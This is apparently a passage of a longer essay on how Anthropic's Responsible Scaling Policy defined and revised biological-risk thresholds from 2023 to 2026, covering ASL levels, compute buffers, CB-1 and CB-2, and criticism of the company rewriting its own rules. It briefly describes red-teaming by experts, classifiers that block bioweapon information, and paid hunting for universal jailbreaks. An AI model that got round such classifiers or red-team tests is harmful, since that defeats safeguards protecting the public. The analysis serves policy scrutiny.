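In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) told customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude, and compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. The promise to pause would constrain the company only if a later model reached ASL-3, which Anthropic thought might happen within a year or two.

### What came from the biology project

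The findings' influence is clearest in the description of ASL-2. Anthropic's example of an ASL-2 model was one that can provide information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Amodei had told senators almost the same thing in July.

The full definition of ASL-2 covers models that provide information related to catastrophic misuse but add little to what people can find with a search engine. It also covers models that provide information that is hard to find elsewhere, but too inconsistently to raise the risk much. Citing its red teaming, Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 and similar models fitted the first description and sometimes the second, so it placed Claude 2 at ASL-2.

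Anthropic wrote this definition after seeing the results, so Claude 2's classification recorded the experts' judgement and was not a new test of the model. Anthropic also wrote that its earlier biology evaluation had shown "a model similar to Claude 2" to be "strictly below ASL-3", which is the closest it came to identifying the model the experts had probed. But the policy contained no score that separated ASL-2 from ASL-3 in biology, so "strictly below" can only have meant that the experts and staff thought the danger was clearly smaller. Anthropic didn't know how much larger a model would have to be to pose a significant risk, and saw a real chance that the next generation would qualify.

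The July post described what a model could do in terms that the September policy reused in its test for releasing an ASL-3 model. World-class experts working with prompt engineers had to try to get dangerous information out of the model. The model passed only if they failed to get it at a level of "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" that significantly enables catastrophic misuse.

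Anthropic expected this test to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject, a looser requirement than the 100 hours or more in the July procedure. The policy is stricter about testers' qualifications, ruling out people with only general expertise in a broad field, as well as the students Senator Blumenthal had objected to.

Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the test "may involve" the kind of controlled comparison that the biology project had lacked. The comparison was optional, so a model could still pass on expert judgement alone.

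### A threshold without a number

Under the policy, a model reaches ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm by spreading dangerous capabilities, lowering their cost or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic measured the increase against what people could do with search engines and textbooks, and expected it to appear first among non-state attackers.

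The baseline left out other companies' language models because otherwise each developer could have pointed to its competitors' dangerous models and argued that its own added no risk, which Anthropic called a "race to the bottom". A model could still return to ASL-2 if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available in other ways.

Two further rules stop a developer from relying on refusals to stay below the threshold:

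- The test covers what a model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. That work includes fine-tuning, better prompts and connecting the model to other tools. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million.
- The ASL-3 standard applies if the model is dangerous at any stage of training, including before it has learned to refuse anything.

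The second rule matters because a thief might obtain an early copy. Together, the two rules address a weakness of the biology project, in which the model's refusal training may have hidden some of its knowledge.

The policy set a numerical threshold for its other route to ASL-3, an early ability to replicate autonomously. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, and allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five. This rule was cautious, because a model that succeeds on only one try in ten, with each try independent, has a 65 percent chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

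For biology, Anthropic had only a plan for producing a test, in three stages:

1. **Threat models.** Decide which people might attempt which kinds of attack, how likely each is, how bad it would be and how much a model affects it.
2. **Capabilities.** Decide which abilities in a model would raise the risk of that attack above an acceptable level. This requires a clear account of the existing risk.
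3. **Evaluations.** Find something measurable that shows a model has such an ability or will have it after further scaling.

Anthropic intended to work through these stages with biosecurity experts, in a written report and a series of workshops. Gryphon's workshops were probably part of this.

The difference between the two thresholds reflects how much evidence the company had for each. For autonomy, it could draw on ARC Evals, which had already written tasks and run them on Claude. For biology, the threshold was an increase in risk over search engines and textbooks, but nobody had measured how well people performed with those tools, so any number would have been arbitrary. The company acknowledged fundamental disagreements at every stage, from which threats matter to how much extra risk is meaningful.

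### The compute buffer

A model can pass a dangerous level of capability during training before anyone notices, because thorough tests take time and developers run them only at intervals. Anthropic responded with a warning-sign evaluation, a test set to trigger somewhat below the feared capability. Anthropic measured the gap between the trigger point and that capability in effective compute, the amount of computing it would take to reach a model's level of ability without any improvement in training methods. For example, a new method that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles a developer's effective compute on the same chips.

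Anthropic promised to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to aim for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning sign and the dangerous capability. If the warning sign appears at 100 units and the dangerous capability at 600, a model tested at 99 units would narrowly fail to trigger the warning. The next test would come at 396 units at the latest and would trigger it, leaving room for about another 1.5-fold increase before the dangerous capability appears.

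The extra margin gives the testers time to finish. If a training run uses computing power at a steady rate and the test on day 20 happens just before the warning sign appears, the next test is on day 80 and the model reaches the dangerous level on about day 120. Training could therefore continue for up to 40 days during the evaluation.

Anthropic also promised a test every three months, because better prompts and tools can make a finished model more capable without any new training run. If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures weren't ready, the company would pause training and study the result. It would then do one of the following:

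- If the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one and amend the policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close to the danger, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
- If the model had already passed the danger, it would lock down access to the model's parameters at once and consider deleting them.

The arithmetic is sound, but it protects people only if the gap really is sixfold. If the dangerous capability in the example appeared at 300 units instead of 600, a model could acquire it before the test at 396. To check the size of the gap, Anthropic would have needed to know how much compute separates a given test score from a real ability to help with an attack. In biology, it did not know which score mattered or how fast scores would rise.

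### Claude 3 and the revision of October 2024

Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first new generation of models to come under the policy. Anthropic kept the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, at ASL-2 and published an overview of the assessment. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy that October, it listed several shortcomings in its testing. Anthropic had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one unnamed subject to establish the sixfold gap.

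Anthropic considered the risk from all of these failings minimal. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more serious, because leaving them out makes a model look less capable than it is, and the method depends on triggering early. The company admitted that nobody could yet predict the gap with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates, so the sixfold margin was a goal rather than a measured safety factor.

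The second version of the policy, effective 15 October 2024, removed the sixfold gap and the 1 percent rule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods had tended to go out of date. Testers now had to match the effort they would expect from a real attacker and give an informal estimate of how further scaling would affect the results. The company also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

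Under the new version, a model would cross the biology threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. This is easier to test than a general "increase in risk" because researchers can recruit people with that background, but it doesn't specify how much help is significant.

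Reaching the numerical threshold for autonomous replication no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had decided that abilities at that level didn't require them, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that would only prompt further tests. It kept the vaguer threshold for biology.

The most important change for biology was to the burden of proof. Under the first version, a model could keep its level as long as it failed the prescribed tests. The revised policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

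### Why Claude Opus 4 got ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had not determined whether the model required the ASL-3 standard. But the model had done so much better than its predecessor on the main tests that the company could no longer rule out the need, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes numbers that show how close the decision was. By then the company had a numerical threshold for its weapons-planning trial, set at 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet.

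| Participants | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| ASL-3 mark | About 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its margin of error extends to 76 percent, about three times the internet-only score. The true range of that ratio is wider because the internet-only score is also uncertain. The smaller Sonnet 4 reaches only about 2.1 times the internet-only score at the top of its range. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, and these figures support treating the two models differently.

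The mark applies to one trial and doesn't define the threshold. A planning score of 70 percent doesn't mean an attack would succeed. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about the importance of practical laboratory skill, and the tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

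After May 2025, Anthropic largely stopped asking whether its best models needed the safeguards. Any model with general abilities at least similar to those of Opus 4 got them automatically, and the company reserved its expensive human trials for smaller models that might not need the safeguards. This rule is cautious and saves money, but it also means that fewer trials measure how much the strongest models help people.

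The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that monitor users' messages and the model's replies and block dangerous biological information as the model writes it. Their design follows the 2023 reasoning that an attacker needs many correct answers. Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a subject without making the answers worse. It paid outside testers up to $45,000 for each new one.

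Some users are exempt from the classifiers because their legitimate work requires the blocked information. By February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Users with US security clearances could also use a government version of Claude without the classifiers.

Anthropic also left an unplanned gap. In August 2026, the company disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over 11 months without the biology classifiers, and it downgraded its February assessment (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The figure measures unfiltered traffic and doesn't show that any contractor asked for or got dangerous help. But in the first version of the policy, Anthropic had promised that automated detection for ASL-3 models would cover internal use as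 well as customers.

### Version 3 and "CB-1"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. It commits to delaying a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate AI research, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It may still pause in other situations.

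The policy kept more of its original protections against biological weapons than this might suggest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists the protections against chemical and biological weapons among the commitments that don't depend on competitors. Anthropic must maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach either of two thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 (for "chemical and biological") in its reports on new models.

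| | ASL-3 misuse, 2023 | CB-1, 2026 | CB-2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Mainly attackers without a state behind them | People with a basic technical background | A well-funded team with recent PhDs |
| What the model adds | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe | Significant help with making or obtaining known weapons and using them | A substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whose skills a new weapon would require |
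| Comparison | Search engines and textbooks | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Number in the policy | None | None | None |

CB-1 developed directly from the 2023 threshold. Anthropic now treats its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached it. For Anthropic, this classification mainly determines which safeguards apply. In September 2026, Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1 and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In 2023, it had judged Claude 2 to be clearly below that level.

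The harder decisions now concern CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

The meaning of "catastrophic" has changed as well. In 2023, thousands of deaths were enough to qualify. The 2026 policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. CB-1 still covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so under the new definition a weapon might have to be far more destructive to count. Anthropic doesn't appear to have relaxed its biology safeguards as a result, but the wording alone doesn't make clear how destructive a weapon must now be.

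### Criticism of the thresholds

All the biology thresholds depend on words such as "substantially" and "significantly", so an outsider can rarely show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic defends this wording by arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger far too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The history of the autonomy threshold supports this argument. But even an imperfect numerical threshold is useful, because anyone can see when a company departs from it and ask for an explanation.

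*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a compromise in which intermediate levels are each triggered by a stated amount of partial evidence. It points out that Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without finding that a model required them, and later added protections related to CB-2 while judging that Mythos 5 had not reached it. Intermediate levels would set the response before anyone had seen the results, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning and make such decisions easier for outsiders to follow.

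So far, these departures have been in the cautious direction, so they are a poor example of a company escaping its own rules. But they show that the published threshold doesn't determine the decision. The first version of the policy also had a kind of intermediate level, the warning-sign evaluation, and Anthropic abandoned the fixed gap behind it because it couldn't measure the distance to the real danger. New levels would avoid that problem only if they depended on test results alone, without any claim about how far away the danger was.

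Another objection concerns the evidence for staying below CB-2. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case rests on experts and non-experts working with the model and finding that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Three years after the biology project, the most important judgement about biological risk still depended largely on what people managed to get out of a model. Automated tests are easier to repeat, but they cannot replace this work if models already score near the top and still give bad advice over a long project.

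Anthropic also writes the rules it has to follow, and it has changed some of them shortly before they became relevant. In March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed a model at the current level. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. On 26 May 2026, it reworded the CB-2 threshold, and the following month it published its uncertain judgement on Mythos 5.

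The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new CB-2 wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop a new weapon. In February, Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups extra help with new weapons. By June, it believed that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it didn't specify that this meant new weapons. Mythos 5 might have counted as crossing the threshold under the February reasoning, so the change in wording may have affected the result.

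Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It found that abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so promising to define the next level added needless complexity. It had also just added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It excluded insiders because the biological threat it feared involves many people with unguarded access, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It reworded CB-2 to match the danger that worried it. The new wording also made the threshold stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons comparable in damage to COVID-19, while the February report had described far more damaging ones.

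These explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic never presented the policy as final. In 2023, it called the policy a "current best guess" and required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the company's directors. It also publishes old versions and a log of changes, so critics can check the timing. But no outside regulator had to agree to a change before it took effect, so Anthropic itself decided whether the reasons for a looser rule were good enough, even though it benefited from that rule.

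The largest of these changes is the end of the unconditional pause. The first version allowed looser rules if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would have had to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. The 2026 version relaxes the promise because of ordinary competition, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In 2023 it had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Now it may continue partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must describe the comparison in its risk report and get approval from both the board and the trust.

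The 2026 policy added more outside scrutiny, but little of it is mandatory for biology. Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. Crossing either biology threshold doesn't trigger that requirement, however much of the biology section Anthropic withholds. The trust can ask for a review of any report. A yearly outside audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.
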